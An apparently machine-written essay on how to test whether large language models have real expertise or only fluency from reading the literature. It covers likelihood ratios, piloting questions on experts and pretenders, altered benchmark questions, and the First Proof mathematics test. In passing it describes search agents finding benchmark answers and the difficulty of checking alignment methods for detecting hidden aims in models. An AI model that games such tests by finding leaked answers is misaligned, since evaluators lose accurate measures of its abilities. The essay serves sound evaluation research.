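# Testing for expertise in a system that has read the whole literature

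## What separates an expert from a system that has read everything

A test of expertise is a set of questions or tasks meant to show whether a candidate can do the work of a field, or at least judge questions in it as well as the people who do. Medical boards and doctoral examiners have long given such tests to people, and researchers now give them to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word or word fragment in text that often runs to trillions of words, then train it further on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). The resulting system can discuss almost any subject like someone who works in it, but may not be able to judge, predict or design in that subject. Examiners wrote most existing tests for candidates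 who had read only a small part of their field.

### The doctor and the quack

Plato's *Charmides* (Lamb's translation, 1927) raises the same difficulty. Critias defines temperance as a knowledge of knowledge, which lets the temperate man tell what he and other people know and do not know. Socrates asks how such a man would tell a real doctor from a false one. If he knew only about knowledge in general, he could establish at most that the doctor knows something. To find out whether that something is medicine, he would have to check whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and what he does about them is right, and he could not do that without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only someone who practices the same craft can tell a real practitioner from a false one.

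Benjamin Jowett's translation of the *Charmides* uses the word "pretender" for the false doctor. The word suits a machine well enough if it doesn't imply an intent to deceive. A pretender here is a candidate that draws on the literature to produce what experts would say, but lacks the competence the examiner is looking for.

Socrates does not consider that a patient who knows no medicine can still judge a doctor by counting how many of the doctor's other patients recovered. This kind of check works when results come quickly and depend more on skill than on luck, but his argument still holds when results come late or only a specialist can interpret them.

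Wide reading makes expertise harder to test because an ordinary examination only samples a subject. An examiner who asks forty of the thousands of possible questions assumes that a person who answers them could have answered most of the rest, and that nobody would memorise the whole subject without coming to understand it. These assumptions are reasonable for people, but they fail for a candidate whose training data include the textbook, the papers behind it and the forums where students discuss last year's questions. Laymen also lose their usual cue, which is fluent technical language. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out that citizens take such language as a sign of expertise because they have few other reliable signs.

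Millière and Buckner reject the comparison between an LLM and the machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by finding each reply in a store of all possible exchanges. LLMs produce text that is absent from their training data, and they can memorise only so much. Millière and Buckner take more seriously the sceptical view that LLMs interpolate, and so may do well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases far from them. If this is right, an examiner can look for failures in cases far from the training examples.

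### Talking about the work and doing it

The most useful vocabulary comes from Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime). Towards the end of the 1990s, he found that he was arguing technical points with them although he was no physicist. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) gave the first full account of the interactional expertise he had acquired, which is fluency in a field's technical talk without the ability to do its work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work and add to it.

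Collins and his colleague Robert Evans later placed both on a scale, which Physics World's review *Spot the physicist* describes. At the bottom is "beer-mat" knowledge, enough for a pub quiz. Above it come knowledge from popular books and then knowledge from original research papers. Interactional expertise is higher still, because it includes some of the tacit knowledge that members of a research community share but have not written down. So a candidate that had done nothing but read every paper in a field would fall short of interactional expertise, let alone the ability to contribute.

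Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game. A judge who belongs to the group being imitated questions a genuine member and an imitator, without knowing which is which, and tries to tell them apart by their answers. Collins himself has passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, under rules that excluded mathematical questions on the ground that physicists do little mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers. The Physics World reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who replied that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another specialty would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass the game. A pass is therefore not evidence of competence with the kinds of questions that the rules exclude.

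Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a community needs both talk and practice to maintain its understanding, but that one person can acquire that understanding through immersion in the talk alone. Their "strong interactional hypothesis" is that, in principle, no test that uses only language can tell a complete interactional expert, who has learned only through talk, from a contributory one, who can also do the work. They offer this as a conjecture that may well be false. They ran imitation games with blind people, hoping to find where it broke down, and were surprised not to find the limit. If the hypothesis holds, questions alone can't establish whether a candidate can do the work, so an examiner will have to ask for some of it.

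### The dispute over language models

Collins thinks people can learn through language alone, and he accepts that a learner needs no human-like body. On the latter point he sided with the AI pioneer Douglas Lenat, who had cited a woman, almost totally disabled from birth, whose speech was nonetheless fluent. But by "language" Collins means a social practice, mostly spoken, that people absorb by belonging to a group, and he maintains that computers do not go through that socialisation. He applied the sociology of knowledge to current AI in a 2024 paper, and *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) develops the case that LLMs gain an expert's fluency from written text, without socialisation.

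Collins's best evidence that something is missing from the text concerns how scientists choose what to ignore. He sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard detector design. One called it professionally done, but they chose not to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were incestuous, and the style seemed wrong. Little of this is in print as a rule that anyone could apply. A second case comes from the early days of a type of gas laser. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram set a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept a connecting lead short. It became common knowledge only later that this worked because a short lead has low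 inductance, so until then reading the whole literature would not have been enough to build a working laser.

Collins and Thorne concede that text statistics might reproduce some of the physicists' criteria, since mainstream papers outnumber fringe ones. They doubt that physicists would accept this substitute, because it would also reject every radical idea when it first appeared.

The opposing view is that text conveys enough of the practice. People write down a good deal of what they do, including what went wrong and what a colleague advised, and a system trained to predict all of it may do best by forming some internal counterpart of the judgment behind it. Millière and Buckner warn against assuming that a system trained to predict words can do nothing else. They cite an experiment in which models trained only on sentences with subject and verb side by side still applied the agreement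 rule correctly when many words stood between the two. Grammar is a long way from physics, but the result shows generalisation beyond the examples under controlled conditions. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, goes further and argues that LLMs can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Davies's definition concerns the causal structure inside a system, roughly whether one inner state is responsible for its behaviour across all the cases that a rule covers, whereas Collins's concerns membership of a group. They could both be right, since a system might have the structure without the membership, and an examiner needs to know whether the structure is enough.

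The two sides predict different results. Collins and Thorne expect an LLM to succeed where the written discussion has settled and to fail on questions nobody has discussed. On their view, the LLM will get each of those questions right once people have written about it, but will do no better on the next new one. If text conveys enough of the practice, the LLM should also succeed on new questions that share a structure with old ones, and should still succeed when the wording changes.

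The evidence so far is thin, and some of it counts against the views of the people who gathered it. Collins and Thorne use the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant then has a better chance of winning if he switches to the remaining door. In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version with glass doors, and it still advised switching. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to the published discussion or to manual correction. But when Collins tried his own version, with opaque doors and goats that defecate on their way in, ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne call this result puzzling, and it looks like the transfer that the theory rules out.

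An April 2025 study set the Monty Hall game after an apocalypse. All 20 LLMs tested advised switching, while all ten people whose answers were counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. The contrast is striking but less clean than it looks. The study excluded four of the fourteen human replies, two for giving no explanation and two for disputing the original puzzle. It also explained the standard solution to the people first, which hinted that the new detail mattered. The LLMs are also old by now.

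A test by Collins, Grote and colleagues comes closer to measuring expert judgment. They asked a panel of LLMs to write a physics journal paper reporting that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Only one or two of the LLMs noticed that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a pair, because the signal's frequency would be too low. It is a good question, and writing it took an insider's knowledge. But the prompt told the systems to write the paper, so a system may have complied without mentioning an objection it would raise if asked whether the report was credible. Millière and Buckner point out more generally that failure, like success, can have causes unrelated to the competence being tested.

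The answer may also differ by field. The newsletter post *faking versus making* suggests that Collins's distinction will matter less in mathematics, where a reader can get from what they have read to new results by following the axioms, than in fields where authorities disagree and later work overturns earlier findings. A test designer would do better to answer the question separately for each field.

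### What a pass is worth

Suppose the examiner has a probe, a question or task on which experts and pretenders should do differently. Its evidential value is its likelihood ratio, the probability that an expert gives a certain result divided by the probability that a pretender gives it:

likelihood ratio = P(result | expert) / P(result | pretender)

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If experts pass a probe 90% of the time and pretenders 10%, a pass has a ratio of 9. An examiner who gives a candidate a 20% chance of being an expert starts with odds of 1 to 4, and a pass raises them to 9 to 4, or about 69%. Among 100 such candidates, 18 of the 20 experts and 8 of the 80 pretenders would pass, so almost a third of those who pass would be pretenders. A fail has a ratio of 1 to 9, which is equally strong evidence in the other direction, and lowers the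 probability from 20% to just under 3%.

The formula does not include difficulty. If experts pass a very hard question 30% of the time and pretenders 25%, a pass raises the examiner's estimate that the candidate is an expert only from 20% to about 23%. Examiners who make a test harder until most candidates fail can easily end up with questions like this. They need discrimination, a wide gap between the two pass rates, and can measure it only by trying the question on known experts and known pretenders. The 10% in the example also applies only to pretenders at a particular time, and training a system to pass the test raises it. An examiner can multiply by 9 again after a second pass only if pretenders that passed the first probe are no more likely than other pretenders to pass the second.

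### Three things a test may aim at

The ratio means little until the examiner decides what counts as an expert. The examiner may want to test whether the candidate knows what is already known, such as how an interferometer works or what the standard objection to a theory is. Wide reading supplies this knowledge directly, so a good score is a real achievement but not evidence of any other ability. The examiner may also want to test whether the candidate can judge a new case, as the physicists did with the professor's paper and as the LLMs failed to do with the overweight neutron star, or whether the candidate can do the practical work, such as getting the laser to fire.

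A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Collins could write the neutron-star question but could not have built the detector. Someone who copied the inverted capacitor could have a working laser and no idea why it worked. If an examiner measures one ability and reports another, no statistics can correct the mistake. With LLMs, the tempting mistake is to measure knowledge of the literature, which is easy to score, and report it as judgment.

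The distinction matters most when people hand research over to AI systems. Socrates grants Critias that a household or a state would run without error if its members did only what they understood and left the rest to those who had the knowledge, but this depends on finding out who has it. In much research, an overseer can check the work along the way by running the code or repeating the measurement. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, often can't be checked like this. A proposed method for detecting hidden aims in a model may read well, pass review, and fail only on a later and more capable model. An overseer who can't tell a sound proposal from a merely plausible one has to rely on how the system did on other questions, where somebody knew the answer. The field is also young, and if Collins is right about young fields, much of what its best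 researchers rely on is still shared only in conversation, so a system that has read everything will not have learned it.

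## Describing the pretender and piloting questions against it

To measure a probe's likelihood ratio, an examiner needs known experts and known pretenders. The examiner can usually find a few experts but has no ready supply of pretenders, so he or she starts by writing a description of what a pretender can draw on.

### What the pretender has

The pretender has the literature and the preprints, lecture notes and forum threads around it. It can search the web during the test if the candidate can. It also has every earlier version of the test that anyone has posted, samples of how experts write, and any opinions the judges have published. The description should be generous about these resources, because a question that defeats a well-equipped pretender will usually defeat a less well-equipped one, but the reverse doesn't follow.

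Live search compromises questions most when they are already public. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran search agents (LLMs that look things up over many steps) on six public sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent Tongyi Deep Research came across the actual answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% right in the largest group of these cases. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set. But leaks raised overall scores by at most 4%, presumably because the agents would have got many of those questions right anyway. An examiner can avoid the problem by writing new questions, but only until somebody posts them.

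Expert style is even easier to produce. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a small model, 1,140 open questions with and without an instruction to answer as some kind of expert. A second model graded the answers blind on a five-point scale. The instructions raised the grade for depth of expertise from 3.64 to between 3.82 and 3.92, while accuracy stayed level or fell slightly and clarity fell. The exact sizes mean little with one small model and one AI judge, but tests with an answer key support the finding on accuracy. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) told six models that they were world-class experts and found no reliable gain on hard multiple-choice questions, except for one model on one of the two question sets. A one-line instruction may be enough to raise the marks given by a judge who rewards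 depth, so every machine control should get that instruction.

When people grade free answers, knowing who the judges are can affect a test-taker's score. The examiner can give the controls the judges' names and papers and see whether the controls' scores rise.

### Building the pretenders

The simplest control is a retrieval-only system, which runs a keyword search over the literature and answers from the results. Kassis (2026) tested keyword search in *mimeo*, a tool that compiles a named person's public work into a file intended to make an AI agent work more like that person. Kassis asked the agent 20 questions, each with an answer in a single record of the collection. The agent answered at most 10 from memory, and 15 to 17 when given passages from a keyword search over the same records. Questions like these test access to the literature, so an examiner looking for judgment can drop them.

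The second control is a model told to play the expert. Kassis built two, one from a single line of instruction and the other from a long profile that a model wrote from memory. On the same 20 questions, the plain agent never attributed a wrong position to the expert, because it declined to answer when it didn't know. The agent with the one-line instruction made this error on one to three questions, and the agent with the profile on three or four, depending on which of four AI models graded the answers. The difference between the plain agent and the other two appeared with all four graders, but 20 questions are too few to establish it. It suggests that a model playing an expert may be detectable because it answers questions where an expert would admit ignorance.

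Piloting questions on machines can't show what a clever person could work out, so the examiner also needs to try them on capable people from other fields, with time and a search engine. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that Basil and colleagues used, people with doctorates in the subject get 65% right and skilled outsiders with unrestricted web access get 34%. A right answer is therefore about 1.9 times as likely from an expert as from an outsider, and a wrong answer about 0.5 times as likely.

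The outsiders need careful instructions, because the tools they are allowed to use change what the control measures. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, let its non-experts use Google, journals and textbooks but forbade AI assistants, and told them to spend at least two minutes on each item. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices restricted to ordinary internet access averaged 5% on a virology test and novices with access to LLMs averaged 28%, though the two groups did about equally well on a long-form virology task. Outsiders with a search engine and outsiders with a chatbot are therefore separate controls, and anyone who secretly breaks the ban is counted in the wrong one.

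Choosing a model to play the pretender is harder. If the examiner uses the candidate's own model and it does well, either the question is poor or the model is competent, and the examiner can't tell which from the pilot. So the examiner needs some controls that clearly lack competence, such as a keyword search, which has no judgment, or an outsider who has never done the work. An older, weaker model with good search and a coached style is nearly as safe. If all of these fail a question that experts pass, the candidate's result on it is informative.

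### Recruiting the experts

Researchers commonly identify experts by profession, certificate or years in the job, as *Mass Casualty Incident Training in Immersive Virtual Reality* notes. All three are indirect measures of skill, so if experts and pretenders score alike, the questions may not test expertise, or the chosen experts may not have it.

In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) gave difficult pairs of fingerprints to 44 court-practising examiners and 44 novices of similar age, gender and education. When the prints came from the same finger, the examiners were right 77% of the time and the novices 70%. When they came from different fingers, the examiners were right 88% of the time and the novices 48%. Examiners were therefore 1.1 times as likely as novices to answer correctly on a matching pair, and 1.8 times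 as likely on a non-matching pair (the likelihood ratios for a correct answer). A test made only of matching pairs would have suggested that the examiners had learned very little from years of training.

Novices make poor pretenders because they differ from experts in too many ways. *Validation of educational assessments* describes a hypothetical test of suturing that really measures sterile technique. Senior doctors would still beat medical students on it, so the designers might wrongly conclude that it measured suturing. The paper reports comparisons of this kind in 73% of studies of simulation-based assessment. If novices fail a question only because they don't know the vocabulary, a system that has read the textbook will pass it. The controls need to match the experts in everything except the competence being tested.

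### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, gives each question separate numbers for difficulty and discrimination. In the version that *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses, difficulty is the level of ability at which a candidate has an even chance of a right answer, and discrimination is how sharply the chance rises around that level. A question may be hard because it takes skill, because the wording is unclear, or because the official answer is wrong. In the last two cases, experts fail it too.

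*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of fault diagnosis in heating and cooling equipment, had nine engineers answer 40 of its questions. The reasoning was that if practitioners found the questions challenging, the test must separate specialists from practitioners. But that would show only that the questions were hard for those engineers. The test separates the two groups only if specialists do better on the same questions.

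Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, shows that a filter on difficulty alone can let flawed questions through. The organisers rejected any question that a leading AI model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). This keeps questions that are too hard for the models, but it also keeps questions with a wrong official answer, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 of the questions without changes and revised another 1,143. Eight models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision on items where the question or the official answer had been wrong. A pilot on experts who hadn't written the questions would probably have caught many of these errors.

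Language models can't yet replace the pilot. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) asked models to compare how well assessment questions discriminate between strong and weak students, and every model did worse than chance, perhaps because the models treated harder questions as better ones. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) had models answer questions and estimated discrimination from their results. The estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.231 with human data, which is too weak to use for choosing questions.

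The examiner can also look for flawed questions without experts, by correlating success on each question with the score on the whole test, or on the rest of it, across many models. A question that the best scorers tend to miss is suspect. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this and related measures on nine benchmarks, and reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the questions flagged. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found low correlations even among expert-reviewed questions.

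The statistic can mislead an examiner who is trying to catch pretenders, though. Truong and colleagues derive it from the assumption that one ability underlies the whole test, and they show that when there are several, a question can correlate negatively with others without being faulty. Suppose 90 questions out of 100 reward knowledge of the literature and ten reward judgment. The best-read models will score highest and the ten may correlate poorly with the total, so an examiner who removes questions based on this statistic could discard the only ones able to catch a pretender. *BenchMarker* (2026) also found higher discrimination in items with shortcuts or several writing flaws, so bad questions can look good.

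Examiners who do pilot their questions on both groups should expect to discard many of them. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Chinese version of the modified Fresno* reports a 13-question test for physical therapists on the use of research evidence. The 13 experts averaged 115 points and the 33 novices 80, but only six of the questions separated the groups when scored individually. In *Objective evaluation of surgical competency for minimally invasive surgery*, experts, residents and novices did a range of simple exercises, and only four of the exercises distinguished all three groups.

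### Adding up the answers

If 80% of experts and 40% of pretenders get an item right, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2 in favor of expertise, and a wrong answer has a ratio of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The ratios multiply if the items are independent, so eight right answers and two wrong ones give 2⁸ × (1/3)² = 256/9, or about 28. That would raise a candidate's chance of being an expert from 20% to 88%. If 95% of experts and 93% of pretenders get each item right, a right answer has a ratio of about 1.02. Ten right answers then give about 1.24, which would raise the same candidate's chance from 20% to only 24%.

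The multiplication is valid only if answers are independent across each whole group. Test theorists usually make the weaker assumption that answers are independent among candidates of equal ability. Pretenders differ in ability, so right answers tend to cluster among the abler ones. Repeated items have a similar effect. If the ten items are really five, each asked twice in different words, eight right answers amount to four out of five, and the ratio drops from 28 to about 5.

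Uneven preparation can cost more and is harder to see. Say half of the pretenders have read a discussion that covers the topic and get 70% of the items right, while the other half haven't and get 10%. The average on every item is still 40%, so a pilot that checks items one at a time will notice nothing. The evidence from a high score nevertheless collapses:

| Right answers out of 10 | Ratio if pretenders' answers are independent | Ratio if half are prepared |
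|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 28 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 171 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.6 |

The examiner can detect this by looking at pairs of items. If pretenders had a 40% chance on each item and their answers were independent, they would get both right 16% of the time, but in this example they do so 25% of the time. A safer method is to count the share of experts and the share of pretenders who reach each total, instead of multiplying the chances for individual items. This requires many different pretenders, because a hundred runs of one model measure that model's pass rate precisely but don't show how the next model will do.

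Small pilots give imprecise ratios. If eight of ten experts and four of ten pretenders get an item right, the estimated ratio for a right answer is 2, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.5, so the item may be useless. With a hundred people in each group and the same proportions right, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.6. The physical therapists' test had only 13 experts, too few to show whether its first question was useless or quite good. The experts led on that question by 2.7 points, with an interval from 1.6 points behind to 7.1 ahead.

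Multiplying ratios also compounds their errors. If pretenders get each item right 50% of the time and not 40%, a score of eight out of ten gives a combined ratio of about 7 instead of 28. Picking the questions that look best in the pilot tends to make the ratios too high. Suppose 60% of both groups would get a question right. With ten people in each group, the experts have about a 5% chance of finishing ahead by four or more, so an examiner who pilots a hundred such questions and keeps those with that lead will keep about five. The chosen questions need a second pilot on new people, and the ratios should come from that pilot.

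Medical educators often set a pass mark by the contrasting-groups method, which puts the mark where the score curves of novices and experts cross. *Assessment of surgical skills on a novel expert-informed immersive virtual reality simulator* used this method, and every novice scored below the mark and every experienced surgeon above it. When the curves overlap, a score exactly at the crossing point has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way. An examiner who would rather fail an expert than pass a pretender should set the mark higher.

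### A test that everyone passed

In September 2026 Kassis reported a carefully prepared test that failed. Besides the recall questions, Kassis wanted to know whether a file of an expert's principles would change an agent's decisions, and wrote 16 new scenarios, four for each of four well-known figures in AI, including Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy. Each scenario called for a decision that followed from a principle in the expert's public work, but didn't name the expert or ask for a quotation. In one, a 100-layer neural network was failing to train, and the right choice was to rebuild it with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, rather than keep tuning it. Kassis fixed the analysis plan beforehand and ran five conditions: the plain agent, the one-line instruction, the profile from memory, the mimeo file, and keyword search. Graders marked an answer correct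 only if it gave both the expected choice and the reasoning behind it.

Two of the four graders marked all 16 answers correct in every condition, and the other two marked 15 or 16 correct. When the plain agent already scores 94% or more, a right answer can't have a ratio above 1/0.94, or about 1.06, even if real experts never miss. Kassis concludes that the scenarios had turned the experts' principles into choices the model already treated as ordinary good practice. Residual connections, for example, were a departure when Kaiming He, one of the experts, and his colleagues introduced them, but they are now standard. An expert's most famous judgments are likely to make poor probes because the field has already adopted them.

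The result doesn't settle whether the model has judgment. All five conditions used the same model, and no human outsider took the test. If outsiders with a search engine had also scored 94%, that would have shown the scenarios were too ordinary, while a score of 50% would have made the model's score more interesting.

Kassis proposes that the next test use decisions where the expert's documented view departs from the model's default, with raters who know the expert's work. An examiner can look for these decisions by giving each draft scenario to the plain model several times and separately asking experts the same question. The scenario stays only if most of the experts disagree with the model and can explain why. One expert's disagreement isn't enough, since it may be a personal quirk or a mistake. A keyword search can find any departure the expert has documented, so the best scenarios will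 be ones where the experts' answer comes from the pilot and hasn't been published.

### When nobody agrees who the experts are

All of this assumes that the examiner can name some experts, but in a young or divided field people may not agree on who they are. Some mistakes in choosing experts do little harm because they only make the test look a little weaker than it is. If a fifth of the supposed experts are no better than pretenders, the item with pass rates of 80% and 40% will show 72% and 40%, and eight right answers out of ten on such items will appear to give a likelihood ratio of 24 instead of 28.

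Choosing all the experts from one school of thought is worse. Questions that depend on the school's opinions will separate the groups very well and look like tests of skill, much as a test of sterile technique could be mistaken for a test of suturing. Where rival camps exist, the examiner can run the pilot once with each camp as the experts and keep only the questions that work both times. This removes questions that reward taking a side, but it also removes any question that one camp understands better than the other, and those may be the most informative in the field.

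Piloting questions on pretenders helps even when no experts are available, because no group can score above 100%. If pretenders get an item right 90% of the time, experts can be at most 1.11 times as likely to get it right. If pretenders get it right 20% of the time, experts could be up to 5 times as likely to get it right, or the question could be nonsense. The examiner can therefore use the pilot to reject items, but not to confirm that any of them work.

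Where outcomes are known, an examiner can choose experts by their results instead of their reputation, selecting people whose past predictions came true or whose designs worked, although a short record depends a good deal on luck. An examiner who has only reputation to use should report who served as the experts and how they were chosen, because the ratios then measure resemblance to those people.

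## Writing scenarios the literature does not answer

A pilot shows an examiner which questions separate experts from pretenders, but the questions have to be written first. Because the pretender has every published answer, they must be questions whose answers nobody has published. The easiest way to write one is to alter a well-known question. Making up a new case takes more work, and the best questions may come from researchers who have solved a problem but not yet told anyone.

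### Altering a familiar question

An examiner can change one condition so that the textbook answer becomes wrong. Suppose a textbook exercise is to work out how much closer to the true temperature the average of 10,000 thermometer readings will be than the average of 100. The standard answer is about ten times closer, because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. The examiner adds that all the readings come from one thermometer that reads two degrees too high. Both averages will then be about two degrees too high, and the extra 9,900 readings will hardly help. A candidate that recognises the exercise and recites its solution will get this wrong. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake when Colin Fraser gave it a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors.

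A candidate that has learned to expect tricks will get the version with the dropped thermometer right for a bad reason. The examiner can guard against this by adding a third version with a change that makes no difference, such as painting the thermometer blue. The reciter will get only the dropped thermometer wrong, and the suspicious candidate will get only the blue one wrong, so a candidate should get credit only if it gets all three versions right.

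Researchers have used such alterations on language models for several years. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 add numbers in base nine, where 7 + 5 makes 13. It was almost perfect in base ten and much worse in base nine. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. People who understand arithmetic also make more mistakes in base nine, so a drop shows that the candidate was reciting only if it is larger than theirs.

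An examiner can keep the wording of a multiple-choice question and replace the right answer with "none of the others". For example, "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun?" might offer Venus, Earth, Mars and "none of the others", but not Mercury. Bedi and colleagues (2025) did this to medical examination questions in a study in *JAMA Network Open*. After a clinician checked the altered questions, 68 remained, and six models answered both versions. All six did worse on the altered version, by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and about 38 for Llama 3.3-70B.

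A model that knew why the missing treatment was right should have seen that the remaining ones were wrong. But examinations usually contain a right answer, so a doctor might also settle for the best option listed. An examiner can check whether doctors do this by giving them both versions. Say 90% of doctors and 85% of pretenders get the original right, and 85% of doctors and 50% of pretenders get the altered version right. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 on the original and 1.7 on the altered version. If doctors' scores drop as far as the models' do, the alteration has only made the question harder. "None of the others" must also be wrong in some questions, or candidates will learn to pick it.

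*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) gives a reason to avoid asking for explanations at all. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to rule those out. A model may misunderstand it in ways that no person would, so the same questions establish much less. The models tested defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly about 94% of the time, but often failed when they had to recognise, write or edit an example. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. An examiner should therefore ask candidates to apply an idea to a case they haven't seen.

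These models are all old now, so the published drops are a poor guide to a current system. The examiner can reuse the methods to measure the drop on the candidate.

### Making up a case

Another way to get a new question is to apply a principle in a field where nobody has used it. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch carry marks. The examiner could instead ask how many errors two proofreaders missed in a book if one found 40, the other found 30, and 20 were on both lists. The second proofreader caught half of the errors the first had found. If they worked independently, the second probably caught about half of all the errors, so the book has about 60. Together they found 50, so they missed about 10.

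The mathematician George Pólya published a method for answering this question in 1976. The question becomes more useful if the examiner adds that both proofreaders trained in the same office and neither notices missing accents. Those errors never enter the count, so the true number of errors left is probably above the method's estimate of 10.

The examiner can also put two accepted rules in conflict. Researchers running a drug trial should keep to the analysis plan they fixed in advance, and they should leave out measurements they know to be faulty. Suppose that halfway through a trial, one of twelve clinics discovers that its scales have always been wrong, and the plan doesn't mention faulty equipment. The examiner asks what the team should do. The plan exists to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the result they want. A pretender can recite either rule, but a candidate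 that understands this purpose can propose that somebody who hasn't seen the results decide whether to exclude the clinic's measurements, and that the team publish the analysis with and without them. Experts may prefer another solution, so the examiner should mark the reasoning and use the pilot to settle which answers are acceptable.

A question can also contain something false, to see whether the candidate objects. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, used a five-turn interview to do this. GPT-5.1, as interviewer, asked a model to explain a concept, then to give a real-world example, then to supply a verifiable detail, such as a date or name. In the fourth turn, it attributed a plausible opinion to an invented expert, such as a Professor Eleanor Vance, and asked the model to evaluate it. The fifth turn pressed the model on its reply. A model that gets through the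 first three turns knows the subject, so ignorance of the subject can't explain why it accepts the invented expert. Baxi tested nine models on eight textbook concepts and varied how much of a reference text each model saw beforehand, from all of it to none.

The procedure is worth copying, but the published ranking isn't. Three AI models graded the answers, and no person checked their grades or took the test. The models that answered the trap most accurately tended to score lowest on Baxi's overall index of robustness (a rank correlation of −0.817). This suggests that models rated as more robust are worse at catching fabrications, although Baxi reads it as evidence that they are good at it. The formula for the index divides by a sum that includes a measure of factual accuracy, which can lower the scores of accurate models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fluent but false answers 1.5% of the time and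 ranked last, while o4-mini did so 14% of the time and ranked first.

Invented names are also a weak test. Nobody knows every professor in their field, so a polite expert may discuss Vance's opinion without wondering whether she exists, while a pretender with web access can look her up. A false claim works better, such as the neutron star of 10 solar masses, because someone who knows the field can object without a search. Baxi suggests telling models beforehand to put accuracy first, which would show how much of the failure comes from cooperativeness. The examiner should also include some surprising claims that are true, or a candidate that objects to everything will get full marks.

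### Ten lemmas and an encrypted file

In all of these cases the examiner worked out the answer alone and may have got it wrong. A researcher who has solved a problem but not yet published the solution can ask a question with a worked-out answer that the pretender can't have read. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *First Proof*. In February 2026 the eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to a larger theorem. The team posted the answers encrypted and promised to release them on 13 February. Candidates could search the internet freely.

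The team first tried about 20 questions on Gemini and ChatGPT models, and kept a question only if the models didn't find an earlier answer that its writers had missed. This carried some risk of leaking the questions, because even with data sharing switched off, Google kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

Anyone could take part, and the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded the answers. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. But some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much mathematicians had helped. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI first thought five of its proofs were probably correct, then six, and that mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. It also says that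 public models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and that two of these held up.

OpenAI's higher number came from an unreleased model and a looser procedure. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. If a system gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, three attempts will include a right one about 66% of the time. An expert who can spot the right one more than doubles the system's score without contributing any mathematics. Google's team claimed that no human intervened while its system Aletheia generated solutions, but *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) says that the team used its own expertise to pick a preferred solution from two agents.

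### The second batch

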